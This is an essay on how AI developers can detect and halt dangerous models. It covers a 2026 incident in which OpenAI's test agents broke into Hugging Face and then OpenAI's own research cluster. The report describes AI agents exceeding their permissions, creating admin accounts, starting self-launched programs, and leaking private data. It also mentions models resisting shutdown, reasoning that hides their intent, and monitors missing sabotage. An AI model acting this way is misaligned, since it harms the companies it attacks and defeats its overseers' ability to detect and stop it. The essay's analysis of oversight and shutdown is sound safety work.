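When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had the means to stop them but didn't know it needed to. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not which model they ran on.

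OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual account activity linked to a cybersecurity test. Staff began stopping the test, though they still had no reason to connect it to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

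Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, reported for Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agent's attack on Hugging Face only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. OpenAI's own timeline, published a month later, gives the same order of events. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from the timeline that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test.

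Hugging Face had protected its own systems but could not switch off the agents. From 13 to 19 July, the agents attacked OpenAI's internal network instead and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A victim can block an attacker from its own systems, but only someone who controls the model or the machines it runs on can stop it from trying to attack other targets.

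The halt took longer than the attribution. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that the models had started for themselves and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Canceling only the test could have left these in place. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more saved copy from the same family, which was still in light use. Although OpenAI had full authority over these systems and strong reasons to hurry, it took ten days from the first alert to account for the last copy.

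The company may also have missed earlier activity. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents scoped out Hugging Face* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun sending oddly formatted files as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the activity thought it looked like reconnaissance but found no evidence that it had led to a break-in at the time.

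### The timing condition

A stop prevents a particular harm only if it is complete before that harm becomes irreversible:

*time to detect* + *time to decide* + *time to execute* < *time until irreversible harm*

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express the same requirement in general terms, asking whether people and institutions can recognize a dangerous process and act "while effective intervention remains possible".

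In July, OpenAI's slow detection was enough to fail this condition. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, so even an instant shutdown would have come six days after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face could reverse some of the damage by replacing its credentials and rebuilding its machines. But agents had also copied private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of recalling every copy of data once it has been public.

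OpenAI has since published targets for two of the three terms. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and the central control needs 35 seconds to cut off a model, for a total of just over an hour.

The first 30 minutes, however, start when OpenAI's monitoring system detects the activity, not when the activity begins. The targets therefore limit how long the company takes to respond after detection, but not how long a model could misbehave unnoticed, which was the problem in July.

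OpenAI believes its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the team had taken 30 minutes to decide, it would still have had over 23 hours before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the comparison after it knew what the attack looked like and had improved its monitoring for that kind of behavior during its investigation, so a new kind of attack could take longer to spot.

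OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. Its monitors did not run on the July tests because the company had concentrated on work it considered riskier. They now cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and any use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which gives a company short of chips a reason to monitor less.

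The monitors also depend partly on a model's written reasoning. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

Anthropic has built a tool similar to OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026), and has published figures on how often an earlier monitoring system missed sabotage. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, describes testing the earlier system on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The system caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 in all ten trials. If it had even a one-in-five chance of catching each attack in each trial, and the trials were independent, only about four of the 40 would have escaped all ten. The misses were concentrated in particular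 attacks, so rerunning the same monitor would do little to catch them.

A company can also shorten the time it takes to decide. OpenAI's long-term goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. An hour-long procedure is too slow for an agent that could do irreversible damage in 20 minutes, however reliably staff follow it. But an automatic system would also halt legitimate work whenever it raised a false alarm, with nobody checking first.

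Throttling an agent lengthens the time it needs to do serious damage. If it needs 20 minutes at full speed, limiting it to a tenth of that speed gives the company 200 minutes, enough for the hour-long procedure. This works only if the agent's speed limits the damage, and an agent that already has the password to a critical system may need only one action to do serious damage.

Execution might not be instant either, because in some experiments models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

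### Copies the developer does not control

Everything so far assumes that the developer controls every copy of the model. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that it becomes very hard to prevent the use of a powerful model once its weights are public or in malicious hands. If the weights are stolen, the developer may also not know that the theft has happened or where the copy is.

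Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights doesn't immediately spread its full abilities, because running it at large scale takes specialized computing that most people can't afford and that usually sits in large data centers. The cloud company or data center operator, rather than the developer, decides whether to turn those machines off. It would have to recognize the model among its customers' work and then agree to act. A smaller user with its own machines can run a model without depending on such an operator. Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers to analyze the July attack, and the model's developer could not have switched it off.

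Decentralized computing could remove the data center too. Kryś and colleagues distinguish it from training that one company spreads over several sites. In a decentralized run, volunteers or small firms contribute chips from many places, and in the purest form no central server or organization coordinates them. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the copies periodically combine what they have learned. Newer methods reduce this communication by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. The copies of one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes during training. If some machines drop out, the others can reorganize and continue, so switching off one contributor doesn't end the run.

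When Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, this was still a limited threat. The models had about 10 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and performed worse than conventional models of similar size. No system was fully decentralized, although some developers said they were aiming for that. Kryś and colleagues expected large companies to keep their lead because those companies could also adopt any improvement in the methods.

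A developer that publishes or loses its model's weights largely gives up the ability to stop the model later. It has to decide whether to publish them before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model. Keeping the weights private preserves the option of stopping, as long as nobody steals them.

### Customers who depend on the model

Customers may have spent months building their work around a model that its developer can withdraw from its own servers in an afternoon. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a sudden withdrawal could disrupt those workflows. He thinks a kill switch could itself cause economic harm if companies trigger it too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller firms to suffer most because they are more likely to rely on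 the same few models, while large companies can pay for several.

Sudden withdrawal could also hurt people dealing with an emergency. When Hugging Face began analyzing the July attack, it sent the logs to leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Its staff used GLM-5.2 instead to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines. That is good advice for continuity, but following it would leave more organizations holding models that no developer can withdraw.

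Many customers are also badly prepared to stop agents themselves. In a survey by Kiteworks, a security software company, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells products in this area, so the figure deserves some caution, but even the 60% it had predicted would be a large gap. These customers may have to wait for the developer to stop a misbehaving agent.

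Developers and their customers can both prepare in advance to limit the disruption from a stop. Guccione advises companies to list where they use AI and which providers each process depends on, and to prepare fallbacks for the most important processes. A developer could keep an older model available and switch customers to it automatically. Customers would get worse results, and some workflows would break, but most ordinary work could probably continue. Reducing the disruption would also make a stop easier to order.

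### Proposals for emergencies

Some proposals would build the means of stopping into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, described AI chips that would stop working unless their "operating license" was renewed, no matter who had the weights. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but that designers would have to harden them against determined attempts to bypass them. Countries with advanced chips would also have to agree to put the controls in all of those chips.

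Barnett and colleagues, who work at MIRI, rate how close many such measures are to being usable. They see no technological obstacle to controls for whole data centers, such as switches that disable the chips, or to tracking chip shipments and limiting the release of open models. They give their lowest rating to controls inside the chips and to restricting models to particular hardware, which would make stolen weights much less useful. These preliminary ratings from 2025 suggest that closing a known data center is mainly a matter of having the authority to do it, while stopping a copy of a model at an unknown location remains an unsolved technical problem.

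Barnett and colleagues describe a plan they call "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments respond to an acute emergency first and then monitor large-scale computing worldwide. They acknowledge that this would greatly expand governments' power over AI development, but argue that waiting until dangerous models exist would require even more intrusive measures, which might not work. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point raises a practical objection to any kill switch. She says AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centers, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

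Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes by severity. Class 0 includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and automatic kill switches. Class 1 includes shutting down or dividing networks and denying an AI system access to computing. Class 2 extends to cutting off power and halting industrial production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He notes that losing power could endanger people on life support, so leaders might hesitate until it was too late. He proposes preparing now, with food reserves, backup power and secure medicine supplies, so that a drastic shutdown would do less harm and leaders would be readier to order one.

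He also surveys earlier work, including plans by RAND researchers for emergency preparation and coordination, and a more specific playbook from Apollo Research. Another RAND study describes options for stopping an AI system that has already spread around the world, including using more limited AI against it, shutting down the internet and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which could damage electronics over a huge area.

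In Gruetzemacher's scheme, responders must contain the threat and then eliminate it before they relax their controls, or the danger will return. At OpenAI, that meant finding the copy still running on 29 July before anyone could consider the model contained. A developer could decide on its own to carry out Class 0 measures like these. The higher classes involve networks, power stations and other companies' data centers, which the developer doesn't control, so it would have to stop a system before the system spread that far.

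## Whether one company can stop while its rivals continue

Even if a developer spots a dangerous model and stops it successfully, other companies will still be training theirs. In a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thought was missing, as Felstead reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up.

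The argument against stopping alone depends on the assumptions that rivals will continue, that they will reach the same capability almost as soon, and that they will handle it no better. If any of these is wrong, it may be worth stopping alone.

### What a lone stop could achieve

A company can delay the next dangerous capability by stopping if it leads the field, but not if it is in third place. A leader that is four months ahead delays it by about four months. The delay is shorter if rivals hire the leader's researchers or rent the chips it no longer needs, and longer if they had been copying its methods.

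Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners proposed a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on alignment. A company that stopped alone could gain that much time only if it led its rivals by at least that long.

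Stopping also removes one possible source of catastrophe. Suppose three developers each have a 5% chance of causing one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). If one company stops, the chance falls to just under 10%. But the remaining two may take on its customers and hurry more, and the benefit disappears if the risk from each rises to about 7.4%.

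This calculation assumes that the danger comes from particular companies' mistakes. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, then whoever builds one will lose control of it, and one developer stopping would only delay that.

A stop might also persuade rivals or governments that the danger is real. Amodei claims that good practices already spread between companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it. A recent example is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

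But a company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by stopping. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company competing at the frontier to set a good example also draws its rivals into the race to superintelligence.

### Two versions of the race

Whether a rival would also stop depends partly on what it could gain by continuing alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show why. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to stop or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one company's payoffs, in invented units that combine profit, safety and anything else it cares about. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

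| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 in an assurance game; 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival stops. Stopping then pays 4*q* on average. In the assurance game, racing pays 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* + 2. Stopping is at least as good when

4*q* ≥ *q* + 2, or *q* ≥ 2/3

The company should stop if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to stop. Both companies would most prefer to stop together, but if they distrust each other, both will race, and neither can then do better by stopping alone.

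In the prisoner's dilemma, if *q* is the probability that the rival stops, a company's expected payoff is 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 2, from racing and 4*q* from stopping. Racing is always better because *q* can't exceed 1, so the company should race even if it is certain that its rival will stop. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 4 each if both had stopped.

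Suppose one company stops first and its rival can see that it has. In the assurance game, the rival does best by stopping too, which gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, it does best by racing, for a payoff of 5. People who expect rivals to follow a good example and people who expect rivals to exploit it may therefore accept the same logic but disagree about the payoffs.

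Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma because any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. But stopping alone is equally bad in a stag hunt, which differs from a prisoner's dilemma in that each side would rather stop together than race alone.

Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, implies that the race to build AI will have a winner. But according to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has told colleagues and the public that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, which would leave no winner.

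Suppose racing alone has a payoff of 5 if nothing goes wrong, a catastrophe counts as −10, and the other payoffs stay the same. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the average payoff from racing alone is 3.5 (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10). That is less than the 4 each company gets if both stop, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, and a company should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to stop too. Evidence of danger can therefore change the game, provided the companies believe it and count the harm as their own.

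The two sides may also judge the stakes of the race differently. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe would stop the laggard from doing this, but restricting its supply of chips would not. The column therefore criticizes Amodei for giving three paragraphs of his September essay to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

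More rivals also make a joint stop harder. If a company has four rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is about 66% (0.9⁴). If one company continuing is enough to spoil the result, this is just short of the two-thirds needed in the assurance game.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Companies can also stay in the race and choose how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e*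 measures the enmity between teams.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Call that lead *d*. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *d*/*e*

To stay ahead, the leader sets its safety at *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), it builds a safe AI only 20% of the time. Halving the enmity raises that to 40%.

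Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's main result is that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill in deciding who wins. More surprisingly, information can also increase the danger, because teams that know their own and their rivals' capabilities may take greater risks than teams that don't.

Under the formula, the effect on safety also depends on which company stops. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, with complete enmity between them. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so its safety level is 0.4. If the runner-up leaves, the lead and the safety level both rise to 0.5. If the leader leaves, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead, so the safety level falls to 0.1, meaning its AI is safe 10% of the time.

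This supports Anthropic's worry about changing the front-runner. But the model leaves out the time gained when a leader quits and the possibility that the remaining teams would become more cautious in response.

### What verification changes

In an assurance game, confirming that a rival has stopped can be enough to secure a joint stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if the company can respond to cheating. Suppose two companies agree to stop for 12 months, the payoffs in the table apply each month, and either company resumes as soon as it catches the other racing. A company that keeps the agreement gets 48 (12 × 4). One that cheats from the beginning and escapes detection for *k* months gets

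5*k* + 2(12 − *k*) = 24 + 3*k*

This exceeds 48 only if *k* is more than 8, so even slow inspectors could make cheating from the start not worthwhile. Cheating in the last month alone would still yield 49, though, and a rival that expected this would have a reason to resume earlier. A pause with a fixed end date is therefore weakest near its end. The calculation also treats every month alike, but if AI systems were improving themselves quickly, a few months of secret progress might give the cheater a lead that nobody could reverse.

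The New Indian Express notes that a data center training a successor looks, from the outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators embedded in a company could tell the difference because they can examine its records and talk to its staff. Amodei calls embedding them the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

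So far the arrangement has been weaker in practice. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. A rival deciding whether to stop would have to trust the evaluators' word, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions whether they are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine notes that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

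Evaluators might also do harm by sharing too much information. A rival needs to know that a company has stopped, but learning how far the company had got could make the rival take more risks, if *Racing to the Precipice* is right that knowing competitors' capabilities increases the danger.

### The offers of 2026

In its June essay, Anthropic made the most explicit conditional offer. It wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest competitors did the same and there was a way to verify that they had. It wanted several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

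An expectation is weaker than a promise, and nobody yet had a way to check. Offers of this kind also have a logical gap. If every developer promised to stop once the others did, they could all keep their word either by stopping together or by continuing to wait for one another.

In July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Its first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, the total had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

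The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for doing so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a stop or a pause. Their employers could therefore support the statement without changing what they were doing.

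Amodei went further in September and proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk replied, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI. Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and cited Meta's own delay of its Muse model, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

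Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Altman accepted one specific obligation and Musk accepted none. China's reaction was hostile. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei opposed a general halt partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the June offer, this promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. But Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out that it was wrong to think AI could be built safely. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If it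 would not, the difficulty of verifying a pause can't be Anthropic's only reason to continue.

By early December, evaluators had begun work and several companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there was no joint pause. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Anthropic's six-week training delay didn't depend on what its rivals did, and Amodei said he would extend it if security work had not progressed enough by January.

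### Whether companies may lawfully agree to pause

US competition law lets a company stop on its own, but it might forbid rivals from agreeing to stop together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks courts could treat a joint pause as one of these, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

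Under the rule of reason, a safety defense might still fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that its members should not bid against one another because competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court disagreed because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

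The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause. Their position is harder to defend if each signs a contract with a shared auditor who can trigger pauses, because one company's failed test then restricts another's output. A formal agreement among the companies is riskier still.

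Antitrust law causes the most trouble in a prisoner's dilemma, because companies in that position need binding commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. In an assurance game, they might manage with less. Each company could publish its own conditions for stopping, admit evaluators, and stop when it saw the others do so. US courts don't infer an illegal agreement merely because competitors behave alike.

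On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed, largely through their public statements on 12 September, to slow down, and that this would reduce the value of subscriptions. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption.

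According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), the plaintiffs see Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' messages that day as the acceptance. The case was still pending on 19 November. Altman and Musk had said so little about what they would do that their messages seem weak evidence of an agreement, and they are also weak evidence that either company would stop.

Much other cooperation on safety is probably legal. The law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks companies can legally run joint safety tests and share information about threats. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, and Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, say companies need no exemption to collaborate on safety. But Vinson & Elkins considers the rule of reason a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation.

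Altman was talking about evaluators and shared standards, while Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of progress. This may explain why Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law and Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Amodei is unlikely to get his waiver soon. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, and the White House accord gave them no immunity. A law that required every developer to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop.

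Hawley's suspicion has some basis, because a joint pause would protect each company's current products from better ones. Companies could therefore have a commercial reason to agree to one even if the danger were small. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's proposed law. He thinks large companies could afford the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build small custom models could not. A pause triggered by test results and limited to the most capable models would be harder to abuse than a general agreement to slow down.

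### When scientists stopped together

Biologists have at least twice agreed to suspend promising research because they thought it might be dangerous. Both times, rival researchers stopped before any government ordered them to. The table compares these pauses with the 2023 open letter on AI.

| | Who stopped | For how long | What ended it | Funders and governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists, for certain experiments | About seven months | A conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules | The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee, then made rules for its grantees in 1976 |
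| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | Leading influenza researchers, for experiments on how the virus spreads | About a year; they had announced 60 days | The researchers declared it over where national rules were in place | The US government issued funding rules in February 2013 |
| Large AI models, 2023 | Nobody | None | Did not begin | No government required it |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The following February, scientists at Asilomar replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for riskier work and still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

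The influenza moratorium began after laboratories in Rotterdam and Madison, Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including the leaders of both groups, announced a pause so that governments and the public could discuss the work. When they ended it a year later, they said that colleagues in the United States, or with American funding, should wait until the US government had settled its rules. The dispute continued, and in October 2014 the government suspended new funding for such experiments on influenza and two other viruses. The suspension lasted three years.

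A 2023 letter asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but it did not lead to a pause, according to The Guardian (2023). Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, said companies were locked in a "race to the bottom". Most signatories had no frontier training run to cancel, and Musk founded xAI the same year.

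The biologists had an easier task than AI companies do. They gave up a narrow set of experiments and could continue the rest of their research. They competed mostly for scientific credit, which researchers get only by publishing, so anyone who secretly broke the moratorium would have had to reveal it to benefit. This gave the scientists a crude form of verification without inspectors. An AI company can keep an advance secret and still use it to improve its products or train its next model.

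The biologists also depended on public funders who had no stake in which laboratory finished first. NIH could refuse money to a grantee who ignored its rules, which made it safer for everyone else to comply. AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, who often want the developer they back or buy from to reach the next capability first. A large investor or cloud company could make its support conditional on stopping at an agreed threshold, but it would have to bear the losses if other developers continued.

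## What happened when developers paused in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped or delayed valuable work in 2026 without any known government order. The table lists the seven pauses that the companies disclosed the most about. It omits the withdrawal that the US government ordered in June and the release delay that the government requested.

| Who decided | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Duration | Condition for restart | Outside pressure |
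|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face breach | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Customer products and other training | Two weeks in July and August | Safer research environments, wider monitoring | The breach was public |
| OpenAI | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Astra work that met them | From 7 August, job by job | A move to a more secure environment | Lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill |
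| OpenAI | The breach and the Astra results | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | As above |
| OpenAI | A model in training reached the internet | RL training and internal inference of frontier models | Customers' use of Astra | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | New reports of agents probing government websites |
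| OpenAI | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of the original Astra | Open-ended from 28 September | A better balance of ability and behavior | As above |
| Anthropic | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of its next model | Older models, smaller experiments | At least six weeks, November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment | Calls for new laws; a recent share listing |
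| Anthropic | Safeguards against misuse needed work | General release of some new frontier models | Models already on sale | Open-ended from the autumn | Better safeguards | As above |

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, the longest delay of the year. The delay isn't in the table because the company said little about it at the time. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev newsletter article critical of Anthropic, quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

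On 20 July, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks.

### OpenAI's pauses after the breach

After the breach, OpenAI restricted frontier models in its research clusters and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. The public learned of the pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* repeated the account in OpenAI's post, which was its source. Most press coverage of the 2026 pauses also repeated the companies' accounts, so the evidence for the pauses' dates and scope comes almost entirely from the companies.

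In its September account, OpenAI described the pause slightly more narrowly, as covering "certain frontier training". It then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls and used them to check how its models behaved before attempting the largest run. Starting with smaller runs is sensible, although a larger run can produce abilities and behaviors that smaller ones didn't.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, at least ten days after pausing it. Some smaller experimental runs were still paused. OpenAI may have secured its most valuable run first, or the experiments may have used environments that were harder to secure.

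OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The dates allow a rough estimate of the delays. OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents on 20 July and ended its September pause 73 days later, on 1 October. Its two general pauses in RL training took up about 25 of those days, or about a third.

### Astra and the duty to halt

Astra was the first model to bring into play OpenAI's written duty to halt, which lasts until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI dealt with it in four weeks:

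- On the night of 6 August, after several days of test results, staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber abilities.
- On 7 August OpenAI announced this and paused any Astra work that did not meet its new security controls.
- On 28 August it restarted the large RL run, which was for future versions of Astra.
- On 1 September it declared Astra Critical. In the same post, it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release.
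- On 3 September it began the release.

Read literally, the duty never required OpenAI to stop. Before 1 September the company had not found that Astra was Critical, so the duty did not apply. When it made that finding, it had already decided that the safeguards were sufficient, so it did not have to wait.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it did more than its duty required, because it tightened its controls when it had only a suspicion and used the wait to build protections. It also promised to have government agencies and safety organizations test the model. A company that wanted to evade its own framework could have kept quiet until the tests were conclusive.

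OpenAI also published evidence that the protections had improved. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra therefore complied about a fifth as often.

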